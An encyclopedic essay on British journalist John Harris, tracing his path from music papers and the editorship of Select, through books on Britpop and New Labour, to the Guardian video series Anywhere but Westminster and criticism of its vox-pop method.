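# John Harris: from music journalism to political columnist at the Guardian

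## Music journalism and the editorship of Select, from the late 1980s to 2000

John Harris (born 1969) is a British journalist and author who writes a political column for the Guardian and co-created its video series *Anywhere but Westminster*. He first worked for rock and pop papers and magazines, from the late 1980s until about the end of 1999.

### The weekly papers and the monthly magazines

Before the web, British teenagers who wanted to read about rock music depended on the weekly music press, chiefly *Melody Maker* (founded in 1926), the *New Musical Express* (NME) and *Sounds*, which arrived in the 1970s. All three covered similar ground but differed in class and temperament. According to Harris (1999), in *I liked it, I liked it, yes I did*, an article for the Independent, punk exposed those differences. *Sounds* championed the working-class end of the movement, known as Oi!. The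 NME recruited two young polemicists, Julie Burchill and Tony Parsons, and made punk the basis of a political stance that peaked in a musical campaign against the National Front, a far-right party. *Melody Maker* did not fully commit to punk, because its writers still loved Lynyrd Skynyrd and Jethro Tull.

In Salon's *Melody Maker, R.I.P* (2000), a former NME writer recalled something similar as a reader. As a teenager in the late 1970s, the writer bought *Sounds* for its enthusiasm and suspected that the NME's staff were quicker to theorise and to laugh at people's shoes. Harris had also worked for the NME, which may have coloured his view of *Melody Maker*. By the early 1990s, IPC owned both papers, and they had offices on adjacent floors of one London building. Harris remembered the NME of those years as brazen and funny, and *Melody Maker* as a paper whose staff seemed to think populism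 a crime.

*Q*, a glossy monthly launched in 1986, was aimed at older readers than the weeklies. *Select* followed in July 1990 as a rival to it, with Prince on the cover and, according to Flashbak's *The Covers Don’t Lie*, a free 12-track cassette. The first issue sold 100,000 copies, but sales over the rest of that year hovered around 75,000. The publisher Emap bought *Select* in April 1991 and shifted its focus towards new British guitar music. In October 1993 Emap added *Mojo*, for readers over 30 who liked classic rock, with Bob Dylan and John Lennon on the first cover. Mark Ellen launched *Q*, relaunched *Select* and was *Mojo*'s first managing editor.

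Harris thought this competition had changed the music journalist's job. In the 1970s a star writer on a weekly could file late, take drugs at lunchtime and deliver a Marxist critique of a pop record. Musicians could later reach their public through *Q*, the style magazines, the "lad mags" for young men, and the BBC pop station Radio 1, which was at last taking an interest in youth culture. They no longer needed the weeklies, so editors dropped the long opinion pieces and asked for dependable reviews and interviews with news in them.

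### Britpop and New Labour

Britpop was the wave of British guitar bands of the mid-1990s, led commercially by Blur and Oasis. The bands borrowed from British pop of the 1960s and 1970s, and their supporters in the press contrasted them with grunge, the American rock then in fashion. *Select* did much to establish the idea of Britpop. The cover of its April 1993 issue showed Brett Anderson, the singer of Suede, in front of a Union Flag with the words "Yanks Go Home". Pulp, Saint Etienne, Denim and the Auteurs featured inside. Music writers were already using the word Britpop, but the issue linked it to the flag and to a particular group of bands.

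A year later the mood had spread well beyond one magazine. The American monthly SPIN (1994) found "chest-beating, flag-waving, and unashamed patriotism" in Britain and attributed it, with some amazement, to Blur's third album, *Parklife*. British admirers compared the album with *All Mod Cons* by the Jam and with albums by the Small Faces and the Who. In August 1995 Blur and Oasis released singles on the same day, and the press turned the race for number one into a national contest, which Blur won.

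New Labour was the Labour party as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown remade it from 1994, after four consecutive general election defeats. Blair, the new leader, was 41 and had sung at Oxford in a student band, Ugly Rumours, in which Mark Ellen briefly played bass. The party was trying to look young and at ease with the national flag, so it made sense to associate with successful British musicians. They reached people too young to remember a Labour government, and their patriotism had no connection to the Conservatives. The press called the wider revival in music, art and fashion "Cool Britannia", and Blair's circle tried to associate the party with it. In July 1997, three months after Labour won power, Noel Gallagher of Oasis drank champagne at a Downing Street reception. Harris's first book, *The Last Party* (2003), is about this courtship.

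### From Wilmslow to the NME

RCW's *John Harris*, a biography from his literary agency, records that Harris comes from Wilmslow in Cheshire. He went to the local comprehensive, Wilmslow County High School, at the same time as future members of the band Doves, and then to Loreto College, a Roman Catholic sixth-form college in Manchester. He had been fixated on pop music since early childhood, and by the time he applied to university he had also joined left-wing organisations, which appeared on his record. Keble College, Oxford, rejected his application to read modern history. Harris later suggested that those memberships had not helped his application to a traditional and conservative college. From 1989 to 1992 he studied philosophy, politics and economics, a degree many politicians have taken, at Queen's, another Oxford college.

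Harris was earning money from music writing before he finished his degree, and perhaps before he started it. Headline's *John Harris*, a publisher's biography, says he first worked professionally at 19, which would be 1988 or 1989, since he was born in 1969. That work was probably for *Sounds*, which closed in 1991 and where Harris said he got his early experience. Chronologies that open with *Melody Maker* in 1991 omit this stage, but their date fits his memory of walking into the *Melody Maker* office as "a callow 21-year-old outsider", since he was 21 in 1990 and 1991.

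Harris did not enjoy it. By his account, on his first visit the reviews editor leaned over a partition to congratulate a favourite writer on a line about a "spearmint soundbath" in a review of a Janet Jackson record. He also remembered a 1992 review of the Manic Street Preachers based on Michel Foucault's philosophy. His complaint was that writers addressed each other and forgot the reader. Theory itself was almost certainly familiar to him, since he had spent three years studying philosophy and politics.

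In *Radiohead*, a 515-word article published on 9 May 1992, Harris (1992) introduced *Melody Maker*'s readers to a new band from Oxford, where he was in his last term as a student. The article's introduction presents Radiohead as a group hoping to use the power of a major record label to get noisy guitars onto the radio and push out Michael Bolton, an American singer of soft ballads. It is as much about who gets airtime, and whose money buys it, as about the band's sound. Sub-editors often wrote such introductions, though, so the angle may have been the paper's as much as his.

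Harris left *Melody Maker* in 1992 and wrote for the NME from 1993 to the summer of 1995, as Britpop took off. He had worshipped the paper as a reader, and he and his colleagues put up a scruffy shrine to its famous writers of the 1970s on the wall above a row of Apple Macs. He noticed that, of the staff he found on arrival, four had become national broadcasters by 1999, one was writing scripts for the soap opera *EastEnders*, another was deputy editor of *GQ*, and James Brown had founded the magazine *Loaded*. After the NME's print edition ended in 2018, the New Statesman lamented that the loss of the weeklies had closed a route into the world of letters and art. Harris had taken that route himself, although his Oxford degree gave him others.

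His best-known work for the paper is an interview with Noel and Liam Gallagher that became famous in a form he did not publish. He interviewed the brothers in a Glasgow hotel on 7 April 1994, four days before Oasis released their first single. They argued about a trip to Amsterdam that February, when Oasis had been due to play their first concert outside Britain, with Sony executives in the audience. After a drunken brawl on the ferry, everyone in the band except Noel was arrested and deported. Noel was ashamed of it and wanted people to talk about the music, while Liam thought it was funny. At one point Noel walked out and carried on shouting from the bathroom.

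Harris joined the row. He and Liam both brought up the Sex Pistols and the Rolling Stones, arguing that bad behaviour had given those bands an edge and made the public more interested in their records. Harris knew his rock history, and he probably also saw that the row was good copy. The resulting feature, Harris (1994), in *Oasis*, appeared on 23 April under the heading "The Bruise Brothers" and ran to more than 3,000 words. Its introduction compares the fighting to that of the Kinks and the Who, then describes the music as a cross between the Happy Mondays and the Beatles at their roughest.

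In 1995 Fierce Panda, a small label whose co-founder Simon Williams had also written for the NME, issued 14 and a half minutes of the interview tape as a single. It was called "Wibbling Rivalry" and had the gangster twins Ronnie and Reggie Kray on the sleeve. Williams worried about Sony's lawyers, but they rang to say they loved it and wanted a copy. By November "Wonderwall" had made Oasis famous enough for people to buy a recording of them without music, and the single reached number 52 that month, the highest position an interview has ever taken in the British singles chart.

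In a gentler piece from the same summer, *Creation Records* (Harris and Kessler, 1994), the NME had 24 readers interview members of Oasis, Ride and the Boo Radleys. All three bands were signed to the independent label Creation, which was marking its tenth anniversary. Harris and his colleague Ted Kessler were also there, and the introduction jokingly describes their role as holding the coats. The format may well have been an editor's idea, but it gave Harris, then about 25, experience of reporting on interviews conducted by members of the public.

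Three decades later, the novelist and critic D. J. Taylor remembered Harris's tastes approvingly. In *Daddy Cool*, a review of a memoir by Harris, Taylor called him one of the hippest young music journalists of the period and a reliable guide to the many varieties of Britpop. Harris liked the Jam and preferred Blur to Oasis. These preferences are consistent, since the Jam's leader, Paul Weller, and Blur's Damon Albarn both wrote about English class and suburbia. Taylor also enjoyed the memoir's story of a trip round Ireland with Weller. Despite Harris's preference for Blur, his most durable piece of music journalism is a 14-minute recording of Oasis's Gallagher brothers.

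### Q and the editorship of Select

After the NME, Harris moved to monthly magazines. Little, Brown's publisher biography, *John Harris*, lists him as features editor of *Q* and then editor of *Select*. His editorship ended around the end of 1999. His Independent article of 10 October 1999 carries the line "John Harris is editor of 'Select'", and the trade press reported the appointment of his successor, Alexis Petridis, that December. Some accounts have him leaving the NME in the summer of 1995, then working at *Q*, taking over *Select* and returning to freelance work before the end of that year, which puts his return to freelancing about four years too early.

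It is unclear when Harris became editor of *Select*. A start in 1995 would give him about four years as editor but leave only a few months for a senior job at *Q*. A later start fits the sequence of his posts better. Either way, he inherited the magazine's identity, since the "Yanks Go Home" issue came out in 1993, while he was at the *NME* or about to join it.

The Independent article is the fullest surviving example of how he wrote at this time. It reviews Nick Johnstone's history of twentieth-century popular music, published under *Melody Maker*'s name, which Harris found dutiful, as if the author had worked through a stockroom of back issues. Most of the article, though, is about why weekly music papers, and the jobs on them, were disappearing. Harris attributes this to rival products and changing readers, not to a decline in talent. He jokes about people he had worked with and sympathises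 with the "provincial box-bedroomer", the teenager in a small room in an unfashionable town whose link to London was a weekly paper. Harris had been one himself, but when he wrote the article he was running one of the glossy magazines that had helped to kill off the weeklies, which readers had to work out from his byline.

The Independent reported that sales of both *Select* and *Melody Maker* fell by 21 per cent in one year and the NME's by 16 per cent, while magazines for older readers, such as *Q*, held up better. *Melody Maker* became a glossy magazine for teenagers in October 1999. Emap also tried to redesign *Select*, and The Media Leader's *Magazines Brief* announced a March relaunch with a new agenda to suit a changed market for alternative music. Petridis widened the coverage, but found that people still thought *Select* was a magazine about Oasis, however much space he gave to the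 American group Destiny's Child.

*Select* and *Melody Maker* both closed in December 2000, a year after Harris left *Select*. According to Marketing Week's *Is EMAP racking up another failure?*, *Select*'s circulation had fallen to 50,534, about a third below its level in late 1990, and *Melody Maker*'s had fallen to 32,206.

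## From Britpop to party politics, 2000 to 2009

Harris was already freelance when *Select* closed, and he had begun to write about more than music. In May 2000 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, attacked Oxford for rejecting Laura Spence, a state-school pupil. The same week, the *Independent* published Harris's account of his own rejection by Keble, an Oxford college. His first two books also draw on his past, one on his time as a music journalist and the other on his support for Labour.

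### The Last Party

Fourth Estate published Harris's *The Last Party: Britpop, Blair and the Demise of English Rock* in May 2003. He interviewed members of Blur, Oasis, Elastica and Suede, along with managers, record executives, journalists and people close to the government. According to a summary by his agency, RCW, he argues that British music lost its importance at the height of its influence, and that rock stars who were friends of the government no longer had much reason to matter.

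According to Will Brown's *Between the pop and the party* (2006), Harris describes a 1980s mainstream full of ageing rock stars and an alternative scene that hated Margaret Thatcher and sold few records. The main Britpop bands all came from the alternative scene. In the mid-1980s, Billy Bragg, Paul Weller and other musicians campaigned for Labour through Red Wedge, which put on benefit concerts with political speeches. Red Wedge held formal meetings with the party and kept minutes. Ten years later, New Labour had only informal chats with record executives, who left unsure of their purpose.

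Harris thought the end of the Cold War explained much of the difference. Under Thatcher, he argued, politics was so polarised that musicians had to take sides. "Once the Cold War was gone, so was the sense of being oppositional," he told Neil Davenport (2003) in *Looking back in anger*, an interview for the online magazine Spiked. Weller had joined Red Wedge to show that he was a radical, but for Noel Gallagher, Harris said, Downing Street was "just another party to go to". New Labour also asked musicians only to agree that Blair was good company.

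Much of the book's political evidence comes from a handful of encounters. Damon Albarn had a carefully planned meeting with Blair at the House of Commons in 1995. Alan McGee, the head of Creation Records, gave Labour money, dined with the Blairs at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and later sat on a government task force on the creative industries. Creation had grown from a £1,000 loan to a turnover of £34 million, and Blair held it up as a model of New Labour enterprise, apparently unaware of how heavily some of the label's leading figures used drugs. A planned election poster of Albarn and Noel Gallagher, with a slogan about the Tories being the only thing they hated more than each other, never appeared.

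Harris writes that Labour's relationship with pop stars was cooling by 1998. The party was in office and needed them less, and its cuts to single parents' benefits made it harder for them to stay loyal. At that year's Brit Awards, the band Chumbawamba threw a bucket of ice over John Prescott, the deputy prime minister.

The parallel between Britpop and Labour holds for the party's appeal to musicians, which faded within a year of the May 1997 election, but not for its appeal to voters. Britpop was already declining when Labour won that election, as Harris acknowledges, and Labour won again in 2001 with almost as large a majority.

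Reviewers mostly enjoyed the book as a history of the bands. In *The Last Party*, a review for the website Drowned in Sound, Cat Conway (2003) thought its anecdotes explained the music industry better than any dissertation could. In one, Louise Wener of Sleeper vomits during a dinner because her new single has charted so low that she knows her career is over. In the Daily Telegraph, Jon Ronson called the book a "humane soap opera".

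The book's political analysis was less well received. Will Brown found the book a compelling history but a disappointing analysis, because Labour and the bands had too little contact to justify 400 pages. He thought Harris would have found more politics in dance culture and environmental protest. The shallowness of the contact also makes Harris's larger claim harder to believe, since a few parties and photographs are a weak explanation for the end of a musical era, though Harris could have replied that the shallowness was his point.

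Harris himself gave stronger explanations that did not depend on Tony Blair. In VICE's *Lads, Gak and Union Jacks*, an oral history compiled 25 years after Britpop's peak, he named heroin as one of the main reasons the scene went quiet. He also recalled that a band whose single missed the top 20 could be finished within a week, so record companies pushed musicians to chase the market.

The Independent's review, *The Last Party, by John Harris*, also objected to the book's musical history. The reviewer found the book "compellingly readable" but catty, and did not accept that British rock ran in a straight line from the Beatles through the Sex Pistols and the Smiths to Britpop. The reviewer argued that Oasis owed more to Slade and that Blur had learned from Madness, and objected that Pulp got too little space and Super Furry Animals and dance music got none. The reviewer also saw nothing sinister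 in an astute politician wanting to be seen with successful musicians, and noted that Albarn was not even registered to vote in 1997.

Davenport complained that Harris had turned the decline of Britpop into a morality tale about money. He pointed out that Fleetwood Mac, despite having a serious cocaine problem and selling 20 million copies of *Rumours*, went on to make the adventurous *Tusk*. Harris answered that he had no ideological objection to success and had reported what happened to the people in the book, most of whom either made bad records to stay successful or retreated because success repelled them. He said that if Oasis's third album, *Be Here Now*, had been any good, their money would have been irrelevant.

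Marc Savlov (2004), an American reviewer, thought in *Rock & Roll Books* that the real subject of Harris's book was Britain's attempt to distance itself from American culture. Will Brown saw that theme too. The book came out two months after Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq, and Brown thought Harris was working toward a point about British subservience in both music and politics but shied away from making it.

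A television version of the book has yet to appear. Headline's biography of Harris describes the book as "currently being developed for television". The same words appear in The List's *John Harris and Jude Rogers Maybe I'm Amazed*, a listing for an event about his 2025 book, but they are probably the publisher's text rather than independent confirmation. Hachette's biography, which was online in August 2026, does not mention the adaptation. No broadcaster appears to have announced a cast or a date by December 2026, and it is unclear whether the project is still in development.

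### So Now Who Do We Vote For?

Harris had shared the enthusiasm for Blair. As editor of *Select*, he printed a double-page image of him. *Telling it like it is?*, a spring 2005 review by Matthew Brown, mentions the image alongside Harris's delight at the 1997 election, which suggests he was running the magazine by about then. Harris later wrote in his second book, *So Now Who Do We Vote For?*, that the memory of the image filled him with "a shivering embarrassment". Faber published the book in January 2005, a few months before a general election. It was for voters who, much like some of the musicians in *The Last Party*, had supported Labour and asked for little in return.

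In Harris's childhood home "the Labour Party was like Church", according to a passage quoted in Brendan O'Neill's Spectator review, *A floating, maybe drowning voter* (2005). One morning in 1985, when Harris was 15, he found a membership form beside his cereal bowl. He joined, argued with Trotskyists in the party's youth wing and delivered leaflets, but did not stay a member for long. In 1997 he went back to canvassing, and he cried with delight when the Conservative Neil Hamilton lost Tatton, the constituency where Harris had grown up. He voted Labour again in 2001, with some guilt.

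His grievances date mainly from the four years after that. The largest was the invasion of Iraq and Blair's closeness to George W. Bush. Harris also objected to private companies' growing role in schools and hospitals, and to foundation hospitals, which stayed in the National Health Service but had more independence from ministers. He opposed top-up fees, which allowed English universities to charge students more. He accepted that life was better than under the Conservatives, but wrote that being a socialist meant caring about what kind of schools and hospitals the country built, as well as how many.

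Harris travelled around Britain to look at the alternatives: the Liberal Democrats, the Greens, the Scottish and Welsh nationalists, and Respect, the anti-war party of the former Labour MP George Galloway. None fully won him over. He portrayed Charles Kennedy, the Liberal Democrat leader, as a bumbling lightweight. He also interviewed Labour's internal critics and one loyal Blairite, Hazel Blears, whom he knew from the party's youth wing. They argued about Iraq and fees, and he came away in "bleak dejection".

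Matthew Brown thought Harris had done too little research for the book and assumed too readily that readers would agree with him, but he preferred the chapters on hospitals and schools. In Carlisle, Harris visited a foundation hospital and described how outsourcing affected its low-paid workers. In Doncaster, he met two mothers who had defeated a creationist-backed plan for a city academy, a state school with a private sponsor. These chapters are the most like his later journalism because they show how policies affected people who had no part in making them. At the MPs' offices in Westminster, Harris was struck by how many politicians seemed to have come straight from university. He had taken the same Oxford degree as many of them, but had gone to work for the music papers.

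Harris's answer was tactical voting. He thought a Conservative government would be the worst result, so the right vote depended on the constituency. According to a reader's blog post, *The Election* (2005), he advised readers with a Labour MP to check how the MP had voted on Iraq, foundation hospitals and tuition fees, using the records in his appendix. If the seat was safe, they could vote for another party to cut the majority. The blogger, who had always voted Labour, lived in a safe Conservative seat and concluded that a Labour vote there would only endorse the war.

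Harris called it "cruel kindness" for Labour voters to desert the party briefly in order to revive it. Progressive Britain's *Don't look back in anger* (2005), an article from the Labour-modernising magazine Progress, called that dangerous. Blair's majorities depended on other parties' supporters voting Labour in marginal seats to keep the Conservatives out. In 1992 John Major won 41 per cent of the vote and a majority of 21, while in 2001 Blair won a slightly smaller share but a majority of 167. If this tactical voting broke down, the Conservatives could win.

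The writer also doubted that a weakened Labour party would move to the left, and noted that hardly any of the Labour figures in the book thought it would. Even Roy Hattersley, a former deputy leader and a critic of Blair, told Harris, "I don't think political parties ever improve with failure". Matthew Brown suspected that a narrow majority would push the leadership further to the right. O'Neill, who was loyal to no party, thought Harris described the problem well but was too attached to Labour to solve it. O'Neill wrote that politics needed a kick if Gordon Brown was the great hope of progressive politics.

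The warning about the Conservatives was fair in general but did not quite fit Harris's advice. After polling day, he wrote in the New Statesman that he favoured protest votes in safe Labour seats whose MPs were loyal to Blair (Harris, 2005, *So who did I vote for in the end?*). He also named four closer contests where he would have voted Liberal Democrat, and said he might even have backed Galloway in Bethnal Green and Bow. In all five seats, Labour's main challenger was not the Conservatives. Labour lost four of them but still won the election with a reduced majority of 66.

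It is less clear whether the shock did Labour any good. In November 2005 Labour rebels helped to defeat Blair's plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, which they could not have done against his old, larger majority. But when Labour MPs rebelled the following March over schools, one of the subjects Harris cared about most, Blair got his reforms through with Conservative votes.

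In 2004 Harris had moved from London to Hay-on-Wye, on the Welsh border, where the local contests were between Liberal Democrats and Conservatives. When Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, announced in February 2005 that he would screen migrants from outside the EU for HIV and tuberculosis, Harris decided that voting against him was not enough. He delivered Liberal Democrat leaflets in villages where the issues included a bypass and some unsightly greenhouses. He still thought Labour was the best party for advancing progressive politics, and the only one that would listen to arguments for equality and trade unions. He imagined delivering Labour leaflets in 2009, with Gordon Brown in his third year as prime minister. Brown did begin his third year in 2009, but Labour lost the election that followed.

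### Newspapers, television and more music books

Harris was writing about politics for the New Statesman by early 2005. Besides the article about his vote, he reviewed Polly Toynbee and David Walker's *Better or Worse?*, a study of Labour's record that Matthew Brown discussed alongside Harris's own book. According to his European Press Prize biography, he began working for the Guardian the same year. His book probably helped, since it had given him a public position on Labour just before an election. The Guardian knew about the book, having published Billy Bragg's review of it that January.

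Harris was still covering music in 2005, and that February O'Neill still considered him better known as a music journalist. Later that year Harris published *The Dark Side of the Moon*, a history of the making of Pink Floyd's 1973 album. He also presented a 26-minute television documentary, Criticsir's *The Britpop Story 'It Really, Really, Really, Could Happen'*, which returned to the bands and their brief association with New Labour ten years after the chart battle between Blur and Oasis. Contributors included Graham Coxon of Blur, Justine Frischmann of Elastica and Louise Wener.

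Harris was also a regular guest on *Newsnight Review*, BBC Two's arts discussion programme, and had appeared on it by the summer of 2003. According to Little, Brown's biography of him, written some time in this period, he had a regular column in *Q* and wrote articles for several newspapers. His next book after the Pink Floyd history was *Hail! Hail! Rock'n'Roll*, a light guide to the music and its myths, published in October 2009. By then he was also filming at the party conferences for the Guardian.

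## Anywhere but Westminster, from 2009

*Anywhere but Westminster* is a series of short online films by Harris and the video journalist John Domokos. Harris travels around Britain and asks people about politics, usually in the street. The series grew out of the pair's coverage of the political parties' annual conferences, where politicians make speeches to party members and reporters.

### From the conferences to the road

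In 2009 the Guardian had only recently begun making its own videos. It sent Domokos to film the conferences with Harris, who was already writing about politics for the paper. Domokos told Ros Cranston about those early films in *The films that anticipated the Brexit vote*, an interview the British Film Institute (BFI) published some months after the 2017 election. He said a conference lands in the middle of a town "like a spaceship", and everything happens inside a ring of security. Most reporters covered the day's big speech and whose standing had risen or fallen. Domokos and Harris found this boring, so they filmed the airless press room and the stuffy meetings deep inside the building.

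The videos were popular and the Guardian kept sending them. They started leaving the secure area to talk to local people, whose mood was very different from the mood inside. After a couple of years they were also travelling at other times of year, to places journalists rarely visited.

Accounts differ about when the series began, possibly because it had no title until 2014. Some give 2010, and The Orwell Foundation's *John Harris and John Domokos*, a page about the pair's entry for a 2020 prize, describes the series as ten years old. Domokos dates the first films to 2009.

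The series got its title while the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted Britain to leave the European Union, was gaining support. In May 2014 UKIP won more votes than any other British party in the European Parliament elections. Domokos thought the party was drawing on the same feeling of disconnection from politics that he and Harris kept finding. By the time he spoke to Cranston, UKIP had collapsed, and he said the series appeared to have outlasted it.

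### How they make the films

Harris and Domokos first choose a place or, for a longer trip, a starting point, and try to arrange nothing else. Domokos found it scary to set out this way and admitted that the approach was hard to stick to, so some films probably involved more planning than others. He said almost all of them turned out differently from what the pair had intended.

They then stop people and talk to them. Television news does this too, but its vox pops usually last a few seconds each and are tightly cut together to give each side of an argument equal time. Harris and Domokos let vox pops take up most or all of a film, so people have time to explain why they hold an opinion.

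Domokos described Harris as more of a character than a conventional presenter, someone who reacts on camera with whatever he feels at the time rather than telling viewers what to make of a scene in scripted lines. Domokos compared this with the films of Nick Broomfield, a documentary maker whose presence on screen almost provokes people into revealing something. Harris had worked in a similar way in 1994, when he joined in the Gallagher brothers' argument in a Glasgow hotel.

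The films also show the camera and the makers' own biases. This is more candid than pretending to have no biases, but viewers still cannot tell from the films which conversations the pair left out.

Harris and Domokos shoot and edit each film within a few days, with no time to polish it, because people visit a newspaper's website to find out what is happening now. At first Harris was the commentator and Domokos the cameraman, but they came to share the political and visual decisions. They sometimes fell out, as Domokos imagined bands did on tour.

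Cheap equipment made all this possible. By 2009 video cameras were small and easy to use without much training, and nobody had yet settled what a film on a newspaper's website should look like. Domokos saw a parallel with Free Cinema, a group of British documentary makers of the 1950s who rebelled against the traditional documentary and used light 16mm cameras to film everyday life. He and Harris were rebelling against television news and newspaper reporting that rarely left Westminster.

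Domokos also named several films as influences. Patrick Keiller's Robinson films combine plain shots of main roads, roundabouts and shopping arcades with dry humour, and Domokos would have liked his own work to sit beside them in the archive. Harris introduced him to *Radio On*, Christopher Petit's 1979 road movie with David Bowie and Kraftwerk on its soundtrack. They also drew on *In the Loop*, Armando Iannucci's satire about the run-up to a war.

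### The referendum road trip, 2016

Domokos's favourite film in the series is the one he and Harris made before Britain's referendum of 23 June 2016 on leaving the European Union. They decided only that they would start in the south Wales valleys, a former coal-mining area with a long loyalty to Labour. From there they chose the route as they went, trying to speak to as many people in as wide a range of places as they could.

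The film builds towards what Domokos called "a single epiphany" on a housing estate on the edge of Manchester. He didn't tell Cranston what it was, but a strong clue is the title of one of Harris's articles, which quotes someone saying that people with money vote to stay in and people without money vote to get out. Harris was shortlisted for the 2017 European Press Prize for that article, and again in 2018 for "Six articles about Brexit".

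The quoted rule was only partly right. People on low incomes were more likely to vote Leave, but so were older people and people without degrees, and many well-off retired homeowners in southern England also voted Leave. Still, the remark points to a resentment about money that a debate about trade and sovereignty could easily miss.

Leave won by 52 per cent to 48. Domokos felt the film had caught the dark mood of the time and foreshadowed both the result and many later attempts to explain it. He put this down to "some strange form of osmosis – and luck, probably". Cranston wrote that the pair had noticed the possibility of a Leave vote well before other mainstream media.

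That is too generous if it means that nobody else expected a close vote. Opinion polls had been tight for months, and several in the last few weeks put Leave ahead. Nor could anyone have predicted the result from one estate. The city of Manchester voted Remain by about 60 per cent to 40, so a film that was accurate about the estate could still mislead viewers about the city next to it. The film is more useful for understanding why people voted Leave. A poll could record that a voter was worried about immigration or wages, but the voter had usually picked that answer from a list.

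The BFI National Archive later acquired nine films from the series, filmed in places from Jaywick, on the Essex coast, to Greenock, on the Firth of Clyde. Domokos hoped that future generations who wondered why Britain had left the EU could watch Leave voters explain it themselves. He saw the films as a kind of oral history, a more modest claim than Cranston's and easier to defend.

### Election night in Walsall, 2017

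A year later, the same method nearly produced a film that missed a surge towards Labour. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister, had called an early general election when she was far ahead in the polls. Her opponent was Jeremy Corbyn, a veteran left-winger whom many Labour MPs had tried to remove as leader. Harris and Domokos spent polling day filming in and around Walsall, an industrial town near Birmingham. They filmed plenty of people "slagging [Corbyn] off" but found very little evidence of the surge.

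Harris and Domokos were in their hotel when the exit poll showed Corbyn taking seats from the Conservatives. They had to deliver a film by the next morning. That night they drove to Birmingham, where they found lots of young people on a night out. Domokos thought they seemed more like students than activists, and all of them had voted for Corbyn. He and Harris edited until morning and made a film in two halves, *The Britain That Lost and the Britain That Won*. To Domokos, the result felt like the referendum in reverse, because older voters had "won" the year before.

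He told Cranston that this happened on 7 May 2017, but that year's election was on 8 June. He had probably mixed it up with the 2015 general election, which was on 7 May.

The people of Walsall had given them an accurate picture of the town. Labour lost Walsall North that night, a seat it had held since 1979. But it would have been a mistake to treat Walsall as a guide to the country. Birmingham at night was no better a guide, because anyone filming in a city centre at that hour will meet a lot of young people.

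Unlike the vox pops, the exit poll selected voters systematically. Interviewers stood outside 144 polling stations and approached voters at regular intervals, regardless of how they looked or how keen they were to talk. About 30,000 people filled in a mock ballot paper. Researchers compared the answers with earlier results at the same polling stations to work out how support had moved in different kinds of seat. Harris and Domokos realised only from that poll that they should look somewhere else.

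### Who gets to speak for a town

Domokos suggested three things that might have gone wrong in Walsall: bad luck, a bad choice of location, or the "availability bias" of the type of person who agrees to do vox pops. Statisticians would call the last of these self-selection, since people who are angry about politics may be more willing to stop for a camera than people who are shy or late for work. The people he and Harris had filmed that day were mainly older and lived in areas without a university.

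Talking to people for longer reveals more about them, but still leaves out anyone who doesn't stop. Editing narrows the selection further, because a film needs people who are interesting to watch. Talking to more people helps only if they are different sorts of people, which is presumably why the referendum trip covered so many places.

Short vox pops have the same fault, and others. On a London School of Economics blog, an ethnographer with 15 years of research among working-class people in Nottinghamshire and east London complained about the BBC's "endless 20-second vox pops". The ethnographer thought reporters went to places like Middlesbrough and Ashfield to find people who would say they just wanted out. Domokos also disliked the standard television vox pop, and the series looks good by comparison on this point.

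Joe Kennedy, a critic who grew up in Darlington, in north-east England, criticised Harris more harshly. His book *Authentocrats* (2018) is about politicians and journalists who invoke the "legitimate concerns" of a supposedly conservative working class to warn Labour against moving left. Kennedy told Thom Cuell (2018), in *‘Authenticity is a Disciplining Tool’*, that Harris tended to "generalise magisterially" about north-eastern towns. He counted Harris among the "point-provers" and said George Orwell, whom such writers admired, had a better eye for the details of a place. Cuell, who comes from Stoke, called Harris's work poverty tourism and recognised the problem from coverage of his own city.

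*Authentocrats. Culture, Politics and the New Seriousness*, by Joe Kennedy, argues, according to Steffan Blayney's review, that writers who make a show of attending to local detail end up making towns seem interchangeable, so that Doncaster might as well be Darlington. It also says that they treat class as a matter of accent and taste, and say less about insecure work and housing, which also affect working-class people who aren't white. Blayney's review does not mention Harris. The criticism would be unfair to him in at least one respect, since he had been writing about outsourcing and low pay since his 2005 book, and the remark in the title of his referendum article is about money.

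Rhian E. Jones, who comes from the south Wales valleys, made a related complaint in New Socialist's *The Age of Authentocracy*. She wrote that after the referendum, journalists from liberal newspapers went to south Wales and Darlington and portrayed the working class there as uniformly right-wing, though their own papers had done little to employ working-class people. She added that Labour had been losing votes in the valleys well before Corbyn, to independents and Plaid Cymru as well as UKIP, and that local people blamed the party's complacency in power.

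Jones did not name Harris either, and Harris and Domokos had gone to the valleys before the vote, when they could not have known the result. The charge that they set out to prove a point is harder to answer. They went looking for a gap between politics on the news and politics in the street, and they chose places where they were likely to find one. The conclusion is already in the series title. But the 2017 film shows them abandoning a story when the facts went against it, though only after an exit poll forced them to.

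The Orwell Foundation quotes the makers defending the series against "the snobbish idea that some people are beyond the pale" and that life would improve if those people lost their voice again. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Leave voters should not have been on camera at all, but Kennedy and Jones did not think that. They objected that journalists let a few voices stand for whole towns and then used those towns in an argument with the left.

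Domokos's next project partly addressed the complaint about detail. He produced an eight-part series, filmed over a year, about Stoke-on-Trent's attempts to reinvent itself and shed its image as a "Brexit backwater". He contrasted its depth with the "more fleeting capturing of a moment" in *Anywhere but Westminster*. He also wanted to start projects that involved more diverse voices in making films as well as appearing in them.

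In 2019, as Parliament fought over how and whether to leave the European Union, Harris travelled through northern England and met people who were largely uninterested in the dispute. He warned of "the media combusting with excitement, while millions of people look the other way". Andrew Calcutt, writing in The Conversation that September, compared this with research by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which had found that about a third of people regularly avoided the news. The institute linked a rise in news avoidance since 2017 mainly to Brexit.

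The agreement makes it less likely that Harris had just happened to meet unusually bored people. But turning off the news did not mean giving up on politics, as about 67 per cent of registered voters turned out for that December's general election, only slightly fewer than in 2017.

### Prizes, the pandemic and the years since

The films began to win recognition of their own in 2020. Rotten Tomatoes lists Domokos and Harris among that year's BAFTA Television Award nominees for short-form programmes. They lost to *Brain in Gear*, according to BAFTA's *Winners Announced* (2020). They were also shortlisted that year for the Orwell Prize for Journalism, which rewards reporting or commentary that comes closest to Orwell's ambition "to make political writing into an art". Their entry included a film about Labour's defeat and an article on what ten years of talking to people had taught them about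 Britain.

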